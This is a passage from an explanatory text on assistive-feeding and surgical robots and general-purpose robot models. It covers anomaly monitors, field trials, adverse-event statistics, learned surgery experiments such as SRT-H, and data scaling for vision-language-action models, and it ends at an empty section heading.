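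In one experiment, the robot went through apple, banana and grape 20 times, none of which were in the network's training data. Every method tested settled on the best movements within about ten failures per food. In another, the robot was given banana after learning from about 8,000 attempts on other foods. A "greedy" method, which always chose the movement with the highest estimate so far, did badly because it kept choosing the wrong movements based on those earlier attempts. Another method, LinUCB, adapted faster and still handled a familiar food correctly afterwards.

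The tests were easier than a real meal because each piece of food lay alone in the middle of the plate and a person recorded whether the attempt had worked. The researchers also discarded attempts in which a vision or planning error left fewer than two of the fork's four tines touching the food. They conceded that so many failures might be unacceptable in a single meal, but argued that the robot makes them only once per food. This argument is fair in a care home, where the menu repeats, though it is weaker for foods that look alike but behave differently, such as ripe and unripe bananas.

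Touch can help tell these apart. In *Leveraging Post Hoc Context for Faster Learning in Bandit Settings*, Gordon, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2020) also used readings from the fork's force sensor during each attempt. With eight unfamiliar foods, their robot failed 21% less often over 64 attempts.

Asking the user is another way to avoid failures, but constant questions are tiring. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a version of the LinUCB algorithm that weighs the likely benefit of a question against the work it causes the user. They estimated that workload from an online study of 106 people, only 14 of whom had mobility limitations. A better utensil may also reduce what the robot has to learn. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) describes a spoon that changes shape to hold and release different bite-sized foods. Its designers fitted it to an Obi feeding robot and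 revised the spoon after a first session with residents of The Virginia Home, a home for disabled adults.

Learning by trial and error suits this step because a failed attempt wastes little time. If each attempt takes half a minute, ten failures with a banana take five minutes. Repeated failures would not be acceptable when the robot is putting food into a resident's mouth, so for the rest of the bite engineers have relied more on detecting problems early.

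### Detecting that a bite is going wrong

*A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) describes a runtime monitor for the PR2 robot. This program tracks the robot as it works and raises an alert when something looks abnormal. It combined 17 signals: one for sound, three for the force on the spoon, seven for the torques in the arm's joints, and three each for the positions of the spoon and the mouth. It checked them 20 times a second.

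The monitor's network learned only from normal bites. At each moment it compressed the 17 signals into three numbers and tried to reconstruct the originals from them, taking account of what had come before. It was good at this for the patterns it knew and poor at it for others. The alarm rule was:

−log p(xₜ) > f(zₜ) + c

The left side is high when the actual signals xₜ are improbable given the reconstruction. The term f(zₜ) is the usual score at this stage of the bite, and c sets the sensitivity. The threshold has to vary because a force on the spoon is normal when lips close around it but suspicious when the spoon is halfway to the mouth.

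The data came from 24 able-bodied people and 1,555 feeding runs. Most were normal runs used to prepare the network. The tests used 352 runs by eight people eating yoghurt, 160 of them with something wrong. The researchers had staged twelve kinds of anomaly:

- Participants touched the robot, ate aggressively, knocked the spoon, made a noise, missed the spoon, had their face hidden from the camera or sat out of reach.
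- Something in the surroundings hit the robot or made a noise.
- The robot itself missed the mouth, hit the person with the spoon or froze.

In each round, the network trained on data from seven people and was tested on the eighth. It achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.871, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen faulty run would score higher than a randomly chosen normal run about 87% of the time. The best competing method reached 0.808 on the same signals.

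This was good for 2017, but nearly half of the test runs contained an anomaly, and real meals contain far fewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 80% of anomalies, raises a false alarm on 20% of normal bites, and one bite in 100 goes wrong. In a meal of 30 bites, the robot would then stop about six times when nothing was wrong, and it would catch a real anomaly about once every four meals. Most users would soon want to turn the sensitivity down.

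In the 2019 study, eight people with motor impairments used the PR2 to feed themselves yoghurt and fruit in a laboratory. Park and colleagues made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms, since an experimenter always stood by with a stop button. The robot completed 99 of 100 feedings, and the only failure occurred because a participant pressed stop by accident. This result shows that the robot could deliver food well, but it is little evidence of how well the monitor worked. The count apparently excludes failed scoops, because the researchers also mention that the robot sometimes picked up very little food or none.

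None of the twelve staged anomalies was choking or aspiration. Because the network learned only what is normal, it could in principle flag an unlisted event, but only if the event changed one of the 17 signals. A choking person may be unable to make a sound. The network was trained on healthy people aged 19 to 35, so it might flag every bite taken by a patient with a strong tremor as abnormal.

### Meals outside the laboratory

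Researchers have since tested feeding robots in more ordinary settings. *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (University of Washington, 2025) summarises the Washington group's evaluation, in which six people with motor impairments each ate a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. They chose the food, which included pizza, grilled salmon, and macaroni and cheese. One of them, Jonathan Ko, then used the robot for ten meals over five days at home. In total, the robot fed people for more than 15 hours.

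ICT&Health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* reports an accuracy of about 80% in the first of these tests but does not define accuracy. If 80% means that one bite in five needed another attempt, a 30-bite meal would involve at least six retries. At Ko's home, conditions such as eating in bed or in low light hampered the robot's standard functions, but he still managed to feed himself.

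Nanavati and colleagues had expected such problems. With the man who first advised them, they had listed 15 things that could go wrong, such as a cough, a partial bite, a conversation that distracts the user, food falling off the fork or a robot that stops too far from the face. He pointed out that users could solve many of these problems if the robot let them. The web app therefore lets them pause, go back, repeat a movement or steer the arm themselves. Users were supposed to be the first to step in when the robot failed, though other people still set it up and cut the food. Most users rated the robot above their caregivers for independence and control.

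Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, went further and let users change the robot's stored behaviour. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), the team first consulted 21 people with disabilities. Users say or type what they want, and a language model, GPT-4o, converts the request into changes to the robot's behaviour tree, a stored plan of steps and conditions. A user who watches television during dinner can adapt the plan without an engineer. Two people tested the system at home over three meals each, in different situations, and an occupational therapist who had not seen it before also tried it. All three people adapted it to their needs.

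Both home trials are encouraging, but they involved only three people in total, all of whom had helped to develop the robots they tested. They knew how the robots worked and had reason to be patient. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* still lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability among the barriers. The Washington robot costs about $50,000, compared with $8,625 for an Obi. Engineers have not settled all the basics either. Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) report users' concerns about spoon-feeding with the same type of robot, including how it handles the utensil and whether it carries the food safely.

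### Yoghurt in a palliative care hospital

*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the people around a feeding robot. It reports observations of patients at Parc Sanitari Pere Virgili, a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care where about half the patients need help with eating. The robot, Nyam, was an Obi to which engineers had added a camera, a screen and a speaker. Nine patients aged 52 to 86, all with severe mobility problems, each used it to eat a snack on five days. In the simplest version, they pressed a button for each movement. The other versions responded to the patient's gaze and open mouth, and one of these also spoke.

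Nyam's stored movements suited low-fat yoghurt. After scooping, the robot turned the spoon to keep it from dripping, but when one patient had custard, the turn tipped all of it out. Rice pudding and jelly did not work either. The roboticists gradually adjusted the stored movements between patients, so later patients could have ordinary yoghurt and chocolate desserts, always of the same brand.

Before each snack, a roboticist calibrated the robot in the patient's room, which took about 20 minutes and sometimes 45. One day a patient, called Miguel in the field notes, felt too unwell to sit in his chair. The roboticist had to recalibrate the robot for the bed, somebody fetched an extension lead, and at least seven people waited in a small shared room. Miguel could barely move his head, so the spoon had to stop 1 to 2 cm from his mouth. He then ate yoghurt for ten minutes, until the robot could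 no longer scoop up what was left. A nursing assistant took away the rest, and he received his normal snack.

The staff also dealt with smaller problems that the robot could not handle. If the light disturbed its sensors, somebody could draw the curtains. The nursing assistant watched the robot's speed and checked that the spoon was clean and in the right position.

No patient coughed, vomited, aspirated food or developed a fever in connection with the 45 snacks. The formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of about 6.4% per snack for such reactions. This bound assumes 45 independent trials, but only nine people took part. They ate soft food while staff watched.

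The patients were enthusiastic, although they could not choose their snack and the robot was slow. The researchers acknowledge that people often respond well to the attention they get in a study. When they asked an 86-year-old woman whether she would like to keep eating with the robot, she replied, "Yes, with many people," meaning the visitors who came with it. Vallès-Peris and colleagues argue that a patient's autonomy depends on a network of people and devices, and that a robot can support it by bringing that network together. The woman's answer supports this, but also gives reason to doubt that she would enjoy the robot as much if it replaced her visitors.

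### When the user is the safeguard

In most of these tests, safety depended mainly on the person being fed. This makes sense, since she is the first to know that a piece is too hot or that she has not swallowed yet. Engineers can also make it easy for her to intervene. While the PR2 moved, its stop button filled the whole screen, so a click anywhere would stop it.

Even an alert user needs a reliable way to signal the robot. The Washington team's list of possible problems includes a failed network, a crashed phone or tablet, and voice control that does not work in a noisy room. The robot therefore has a separate emergency button within the user's reach, and it stops if it receives no "all clear" message from its safety program for half a second. At an assumed speed of 10 cm per second, the arm could still travel 5 cm in that time. Coughing also makes it harder to signal, especially for someone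 who works the controls with her head.

Henry Evans, who also appears in the debate about lifting robots, shows both the value and the limits of user control. In 2017 he used a head tracker and a one-button mouse to feed himself yoghurt with the PR2 at home more than 130 times over three days. Because he has trouble swallowing, the researchers sat him upright and gave him only yoghurt. Park and colleagues concluded that robots for people who cannot clear food from their airway by themselves may need an alarm that calls a caregiver. Such an alarm helps only if somebody can arrive within a minute or two.

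In the button version of Nyam, each spoonful took three presses: one to scoop, one to bring the food and one to send the arm back. A resident with dementia may not understand what the button is for, or may forget by the next spoonful. Automating these steps saves the resident effort, but she no longer consents to each step by pressing the button. If a patient did not respond, the talking version of Nyam urged them to continue eating, first with words and then by moving its arm too. This helps somebody whose attention has wandered. But a resident who keeps her mouth shut may be full, still chewing or refusing the food, and a carer who knows her is much more likely to recognise which it is.

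The trials offer little evidence about residents who cannot stop the robot themselves. The Barcelona study excluded patients with dementia, delirium or a low level of consciousness, and the laboratory study with the PR2 invited only people who had no difficulty eating the chosen foods. A care home could reasonably start with alert residents who can stop the robot, which would leave carers more time for the others. The robot did not yet save time in Barcelona, because a roboticist, a nurse and a nursing assistant attended each snack.

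## Surgical robots, from remote-controlled instruments to learned procedures

A patient under anaesthetic cannot stop a robot the way Henry Evans could with his mouse, so somebody else has to notice when an operation is going wrong. In today's common surgical systems, this is the surgeon, who also controls every movement. *Robotic-Assisted Solutions for Invasive Cardiology, Cardiac Surgery and Routine On-Ward Tasks* (Koulaouzidis, Charisopoulou and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most advanced, the da Vinci from the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, sees a magnified three-dimensional view of the inside of the body, and works hand controls. Beside the patient, four arms carry the camera and the instruments, which pass through small incisions and follow the surgeon's movements.

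A da Vinci robot needs little stored data about the body because the surgeon supplies the judgement. If an artery runs in an unusual place or starts to bleed, she sees it and changes her plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial surgical robots at Level 0, which means no autonomy. Researchers are now training robots, some of them on da Vinci hardware, to do parts of an operation by themselves. These robots' stored data have to cover problems the surgeon would otherwise handle, such as the unusual artery.

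### Faults in a robot that a surgeon controls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database, MAUDE, of reports on suspected problems with medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used language-processing software to find the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of device malfunctions. The other 1,028 had a different label or none.

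A patient's death can be reported even when the robot did not cause it. The researchers read 86 death reports from the years up to 2012. Half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's medical history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, while 27 gave little or no information. Injuries were more often linked to the machine, with 254 of 410 injury reports (62%) from the same years involving a device malfunction.

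These are the main types of malfunction in the full set. Some reports appear in more than one row.

| Malfunction | Reports | With injury | With death | Team gave up the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Sparks from an instrument, or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instrument moved without a command or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
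| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred camera picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

These are faults in instruments, electronics and cameras. The robot had no model of the organs, so when someone mistook one organ for another, it was the surgeon.

### Conversion as a fallback

If the robot fails, the team can take out its instruments and finish the operation by hand, either through small incisions (laparoscopy) or through a larger one (open surgery). Surgeons call this conversion, and it happened in 780 of the reported cases. The team restarted the system in 334 cases and postponed the operation in 270.

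System errors and camera faults accounted for 59% of the conversions. A system error means the robot's safety program has detected a problem it cannot resolve and has halted the procedure. Only 4% of these reports recorded an injury, compared with 17% of reports of sparks and damaged tip covers, where current can burn tissue while the operation continues. A surgical robot that stops therefore seems safer than one that keeps operating with a fault, as long as somebody is ready to take over.

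In one reported case, an electronic part failed during heart or chest surgery and caused an error that the robot could not recover from. The surgeon decided to move the camera by hand and continue instead of converting. The operation took a very long time, the carbon dioxide pumped in to keep the working space open leaked out, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues think that inadequate training for such errors contributed, and that the surgeon's decision may have too.

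Conversion is also the fallback for robots that thread stents into coronary arteries. In one trial that Koulaouzidis and colleagues review, doctors switched to manual treatment in two of 40 robotic cases, and all the patients still had a sufficiently open artery afterward. So a conversion is a failure of the robot but need not harm the patient, because the person at the controls can also do the procedure without it.

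### Why the reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of operations, and both numbers are uncertain here. The database contains only what somebody reported. About 2% of the reports were voluntary ones from doctors and patients. The rest came from manufacturers and distributors, who are legally required to report but can report only what they hear about. To estimate the number of operations, Alemzadeh and colleagues had to use the manufacturer's annual reports and, for earlier years, measure the bars on graphs the company had shown to investors.

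They estimated that there had been 1.745 million operations, with malfunctions in 0.46% of them. Hospitals that had published their own failure rates found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, more than six times that rate. Injuries and deaths came to about 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%. The database therefore gives only a minimum for the number of events.

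Trends are unreliable for the same reason. Suppose a robot malfunctions in 30 of 1,000 operations and staff report five of the malfunctions. If a critical newspaper article then leads them to report 15, the apparent rate triples even though the robot malfunctions as often as before. Something similar may have happened in 2013, when reports reached about one per 100 operations, roughly twice the earlier average. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practice in 2012, and the FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery.

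Comparisons within the database are somewhat more reliable, if reporting is about equally incomplete everywhere. Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations for heart, chest, head and neck surgery, against 5.7 for gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Conversions were also three times as frequent in the first group. Those operations are more difficult, and surgeons had less practice doing them with a robot, so the difference is weak evidence about the robot itself.

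*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from the same database, dated 2013 to 2023, to develop software that sorts them. It classed 2,084 of them, or 46%, as involving harm to the patient, while deaths and injuries made up only 14% of the older set. The higher share does not necessarily mean that robots became more dangerous, because the newer set must be a selection. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 5,120 deaths, injuries and malfunctions for 2013 alone, more than the newer set holds for eleven years. The newer set's "harm" category also includes a death that followed when a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery.

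The type of fault seems to have changed less. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites an analysis of gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020 in which instrument malfunctions stood out, mostly in accessories rather than in the robot itself.

### SRT-H, a robot that learned to clip and cut

In the best-known experiment in learned surgery, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to clip two tubes closed and then cut them. These are normally the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. For each tube, it then places three clips and makes one cut, returning to its starting position after each of these four actions. Counting each return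 as a step, the procedure has 17 steps.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how the two neural networks that make up SRT-H, a planner and a movement network, work together. Every three seconds, the planner processes the five latest pictures from the endoscope, the camera that looks into the body. It outputs an instruction in words for the next step (such as placing the second clip on the left tube), a correction (such as moving the right arm to the right), and a flag that indicates whether the robot needs the correction. If the flag is set, the movement network receives the correction. Otherwise, it receives the instruction. It then generates about two seconds of movement from these words and from the pictures taken by the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments.

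In a video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier is about to close around both tubes, which would be a serious mistake. The planner switches from the ordinary instruction to a correction, the arm shifts, and the clip goes onto only one tube. Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can follow what the robot is about to do and correct it by voice.

The team trained both networks by imitation learning on recorded demonstrations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, on 34 gallbladders taken from pigs. Other accounts put the number used for training at about 16,000. Two research assistants without clinical jobs made the recordings after a surgical resident trained them, and the system stored the movements of the instruments along with the pictures. Electronics360 incorrectly reported that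 the robot had learned by watching videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons.

The team also recorded recoveries, in which the assistants deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, for example beside the tube they were supposed to clip, and then showed how to correct it. Such examples help reduce compounding error, and Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the planner with a form of DAgger. But people still had to anticipate which mistakes to demonstrate.

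The assistants got hundreds of demonstrations from each gallbladder by using clips that did not lock and by not fully closing the scissors. They made the real cut only in the last repetition. With two cuts per gallbladder, the 34 specimens can have supplied at most 68 real cuts. The stored data therefore contain many approaches to a cut but few examples of how tissue behaves when the blades close.

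### Eight out of eight

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, and it completed all 17 steps on each. According to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, trying again from a better position after it missed a grasp or overshot a tube.

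The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag properly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction, from 18 types of movement, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction usually matters little while the instrument is still moving towards the tube, because the next correction comes three seconds later, but it matters a great deal once the scissors close.

In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, but the robot moved its instruments less and did so more smoothly.

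According to DOTmed, the researchers also ran tests with different starting positions, different anatomy and a dye that looked like blood. The planner and the movement network had not been trained on dyed tissue but still performed well, according to the project page. This is a good sign, since a change in colour alone can confuse a vision system. But dye is a milder test than bleeding, because blood from a torn artery keeps flowing and can hide the duct again a second after someone suctions it away.

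After eight successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 31%. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would have about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row. The experiment is therefore consistent with both a very reliable robot and one that no hospital would use on patients.

Counting steps instead of gallbladders does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate for a whole operation. Eight gallbladders with 17 steps each make 136 successful steps, which lowers the upper bound per step to 2.2%. But an operation needs 17 successes in a row, so the bound for the whole operation is 1 − (1 − 0.022)^17, again about 31%. To get it down to 1%, the team would need about 300 gallbladders without a failure. Surgeons in the United States remove roughly 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1% failure rate would mean 7,000 failures a year if robots did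 them all.

### What the excised gallbladder leaves out

The bound covers only gallbladders like the ones in the test. For the training recordings, Hansen and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of specimens with abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If they selected the eight test specimens in the same way, the result does not apply to such cases. If one patient in ten had such anatomy and the robot failed on all of them, its overall failure rate would be at least 10%. Surgeons cannot send these patients away, and human judgement is most valuable in their cases.

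In a living patient, fat and connective tissue cover the duct and the artery, and the surgeon has to clear this away until she can identify both with certainty. People also did this work in the recordings, before the robot's steps began. A third robot arm then held the tissue almost upright and perfectly still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from running out of the duct. During the test, people loaded new clips and changed the tools. ZME Science's headline was therefore wrong to call this a full operation and to say it was done without human help.

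A living body would add several difficulties. Each breath moves the liver and gallbladder, so the tube is no longer where it was in the movement network's last picture. A robot that moves for a second or two before checking the camera again could place a clip beside its target. If the grasper tears a small vessel, the vessel bleeds, and blood, smoke or another organ can block the camera's view. Surgeons mostly remove gallbladders because they are diseased. Inflammation thickens the tissue, and scars can stick the duct and artery together, so the two separate tubes that the 17-step script depends on may not be visible.

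### From excised tissue to live rabbits

In September 2026, a group from Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota published *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). They trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms, using 849 demonstrations recorded on four live rabbits with small sensors fastened to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments. They then tested the policy on four other live rabbits. It controlled an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts tissue with electric current.

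The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it went from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm in an awkward position. A safety program stopped the policy before it moved the arm, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

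One failure in four is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1% and 81%. The fourth case could be excluded because the policy never got started, but with three successes out of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 63%.

The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the policy which of four phases the operation had reached: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. Yee and colleagues had trained another network to recognise the phase from the endoscope picture, so that the surgeon wouldn't have to. But with the endoscope they used on the day, that network agreed with her only 24.6% of the time, which is no better than picking a phase at random.

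This is a covariate shift, and it would have affected the policy's performance. In simulation, the policy got as far as closing its instrument on the tissue in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, but in only 25% when it relied on the network's prediction. A new endoscope could cause the same problem in a hospital, even if the robot itself were unchanged.

Yee and colleagues added checks to the policy to prevent burns. The current came on only if the policy's signal for it was strong enough twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed and the operator had released an interlock. In the three completed operations, the jaws were closed whenever current flowed. The instruments also have to pivot around the point where they enter the body, or they strain the abdominal wall. Under the policy's control, they stayed within 0.84 mm of this point.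 All of the day's errors above 5 mm occurred while a person was steering the arms.

Before the animal tests, the group compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator and found that accuracy on stored data can be a misleading measure of safety. As the researchers let more of the image network adapt to the demonstrations, the policy's average error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

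Recordings from dead rabbits were of little use for operating on live ones. Adding them clearly reduced the prediction error when Yee and colleagues trained with only a quarter of the live recordings, but hardly reduced it with half or more. They conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. They may well be right, but their evidence is partly prediction error, which they had found to be a poor guide to safety.

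### The case for autonomy, and the objections

Developers' main argument is the shortage of staff. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030, with longer hours and more burnout for those who remain. A robot could also be more consistent than a tired person. In early experiments on sewing soft tissue, robots under supervision matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Kim told The Robot Report that the work on gallbladders shows that AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy".

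The SRT-H project page argues that no learning robot will ever be free of mistakes, so engineers should build robots that recover from small ones and are easy for people to correct. Each correction can then become new training data. This is a sensible way to handle variation in tissue, and the six self-corrections per gallbladder support it. It is less convincing for mistakes that are large and irreversible.

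Axel Krieger, who led the Johns Hopkins work, told Reuters that the robot belongs to a class of robots that "truly understand surgical procedures", but the results do not yet justify this claim. SRT-H kept track of 17 known steps on tissue that people had prepared for it. The Korean network had a similar but easier task, with only four phases, and it failed when used with a different endoscope. It is not yet known whether SRT-H's planner would do better with another hospital's equipment.

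Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* that the approach is impractical. They point out that cameras on the instruments are often not feasible in keyhole surgery, where a single endoscope provides the only view. They also consider 16,000 demonstrations far too many, since ethical rules, cost and surgeons' time limit what anyone can record in an operating room.

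One weakness of the shortage argument is that, as long as the fallback is conversion, a surgeon who can do the whole operation has to be nearby and paying attention. A robot that takes 41% longer than she would therefore takes up more of her time. Hospitals that used autonomous robots because they had no surgeon would have no fallback. A surgeon who had only watched for years might also no longer be good at the difficult cases, which are the ones the robot would hand to her.

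### Starting with the assistant's work

One way round this is to automate the assistant's work before the surgeon's. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* recommends starting with camera control and holding tissue out of the way, because these tasks are a routine burden and automating them leaves surgical judgement to the surgeon.

Mazza and colleagues built a robot of this kind in Dresden. The surgeon points at a piece of bowel with her own instrument. The robot grasps it there, waits until she grasps the other end, then pulls the bowel straight and holds it taut while she works. The researchers trained it with 120 demonstrations on an artificial abdomen. Their network has a separate part for each of the task's five phases and learns from labelled examples which one to use.

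Under conditions like those in training, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while the standard version of the same network succeeded in 10. Two general-purpose vision-language-action models never succeeded. One often began to pull before it had a firm grip, and the other made erratic movements that the researchers describe as dangerous. The assistant's work can also cause harm, since a grasper that pulls in the wrong direction can tear the bowel.

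Without further training, the Dresden robot also succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on real pig bowel outside the body. That is encouraging for a policy that had only handled imitation bowel, but three failures in 15 are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The group has begun testing the robot in live pigs but presents these runs only as a first impression. In all these tests the surgeon holds the other end of the bowel, so she notices at once if the robot lets go.

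A humanoid robot could start with tasks even further from the patient, such as fetching supplies or loading clips, which people did for SRT-H. A nurse can check a clip before it goes into the body, and a robot that stops on its way to the cupboard harms nobody unless the team urgently needs the supplies. Sterility would be harder to check. If the robot's hand brushes against an unsterile trolley, the clip it is holding looks the same as before, so the team would know only if somebody saw it happen.

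## General-purpose robots trained on large datasets

The two general-purpose models tested alongside the Dresden surgical robot never succeeded at its task. Developers of general-purpose models attribute such failures mainly to a shortage of varied data. They expect that a robot trained on enough rooms, objects and tasks will find little entirely new and can handle the rest by recombining skills it already has. If they are right, the gaps in stored data that stopped Henry and Moxi are temporary. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops models meant to control any robot.

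### How a vision-language-action model is built

Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a large language model that could also process pictures and trained it to output robot movements.

The starting point is a vision-language model, a network that has learned from pictures and text on the web to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers convert robot movements into tokens as well, so the same network can predict them. They then train it on recorded demonstrations to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

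log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here o stands for the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, ℓ for the instruction, and a for the short stretch of movement that the demonstrator made next. π is the probability the network gives to that movement. If training raises this probability from 10% to 50%, its logarithm rises from −2.3 to −0.7. Training this way is still imitation learning, because the network scores well by copying people.

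Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a Physical Intelligence model trained in two phases. In the first, the network learned from robot movements, picture captions, questions about pictures and the names of subtasks, all in the form of tokens. The second phase specialised it in housework and added a smaller network for smooth movements. This smaller network learned by flow matching, in which engineers blend a recorded movement a with random noise ω:

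a_τ = τ · a + (1 − τ) · ω

When τ is 0.3, the blend is 30% movement and 70% noise. The network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and turns it into a usable movement in ten steps.

Like SRT-H, π0.5 puts the next step into words before it moves:

p(movement, subtask | images, request) = p(subtask | images, request) × p(movement | images, subtask)

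The last factor no longer contains the original request. Suppose a carer asks the robot to clear the table but leave one resident's tea because she drinks slowly. If the model shortens this to "pick up the cup", the part that generates the movement does not receive the instruction to leave the tea.

The model sends target positions for the arms 50 times a second, and simple controllers move the arms to them without separate path planning or collision detection. That may be acceptable in an empty kitchen, but if a resident reaches into a drawer as the robot is closing it, her safety depends on the model's next output. A care robot would need a limit on force or speed that is independent of the model.

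### Objects that no demonstration showed

π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of housework by mobile two-armed robots in about 100 homes. Such recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first training phase. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web.

This mixture lets the model handle an object that no robot demonstration included. Suppose none of the demonstrations included a shoehorn. The model may still have learned from web pictures that the word "shoehorn" refers to a long, flat object, and from demonstrations with spatulas how to grip similar shapes. Since the same network learned both, an instruction to pick up the shoehorn can lead to a suitable grip.

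Black and colleagues tested this by asking the robot to pick named objects from a kitchen counter and put them in a drawer or the sink. When they left the web data out of training, the model did significantly worse with kinds of object that were missing from its robot data. On complete chores, such as putting away laundry, the omission made no significant difference. The web data therefore seem to help the robot mainly with working out what a request refers to, and are less likely to help it judge how full a beaker is or whether its lid is loose.

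### Tests in homes absent from training

Most earlier tests of such models used rooms much like those in the training data. Black and colleagues tested their robots in three real homes that were not in the data. The robots put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in the sink, working for about two to five minutes at a time. The researchers averaged each result over ten trials and report that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

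The scores roughly measured the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. This measures progress reasonably well, but it doesn't distinguish leaving a plate on the table from dropping it on someone's foot. Ten trials are also too few to establish high reliability.

The robots also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were physically hard to open. When a robot was wiping up a spill, its arm could hide the spill from the camera. The model sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, a behavior that engineers had not programmed and so could not fix by correcting a line of code.

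In a separate experiment in mock homes, the researchers varied the number of places in the household recordings from 3 to 104. They trained each version of the model on the same number of distinct samples, so only the variety of places changed. Average performance generally improved with more places. The version trained on 104 places did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test homes.

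This is strong evidence for the developers' position, because it suggests that varied data can replace a visit to the building beforehand, at least for tidying. But models trained only on household recordings, without the rest of the training mixture, did significantly worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes.

### Why new rooms are worth more than repetitions

Lin, Hu and colleagues had already studied how variety affects learning in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), starting with two tasks: pouring water and positioning a computer mouse. They trained 21 policies on different numbers of objects and tested each on eight unseen objects, five times per object. With 32 training objects, the score rose above 0.9. They then kept the object the same and recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. Policies trained in more environments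 did better in new ones, but when the numbers were small, adding environments helped less than adding objects.

A simpler problem shows why repetition in one room is of limited use. Suppose a robot has to estimate the average height of drawer handles. Heights vary between homes with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and each measurement has an error of 2 cm. With N homes and m measurements in each, the typical error of the estimate is

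√(10²/N + 2²/(N · m))

For 32 homes with 120 measurements each, this comes to 1.8 cm. If the robot takes all 3,840 measurements in one home, it is still 10 cm. The extra measurements give a very precise height for that home's handles but no information about handles in other homes. Similarly, a thousand demonstrations in one care home kitchen teach a policy little about the kitchen on the next floor.

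Lin and colleagues found that performance followed power laws, so each doubling of the variety in the training data reduces the remaining error by about the same proportion. Progress is therefore fast at first, but later improvements need far more data.

### The results of 2026

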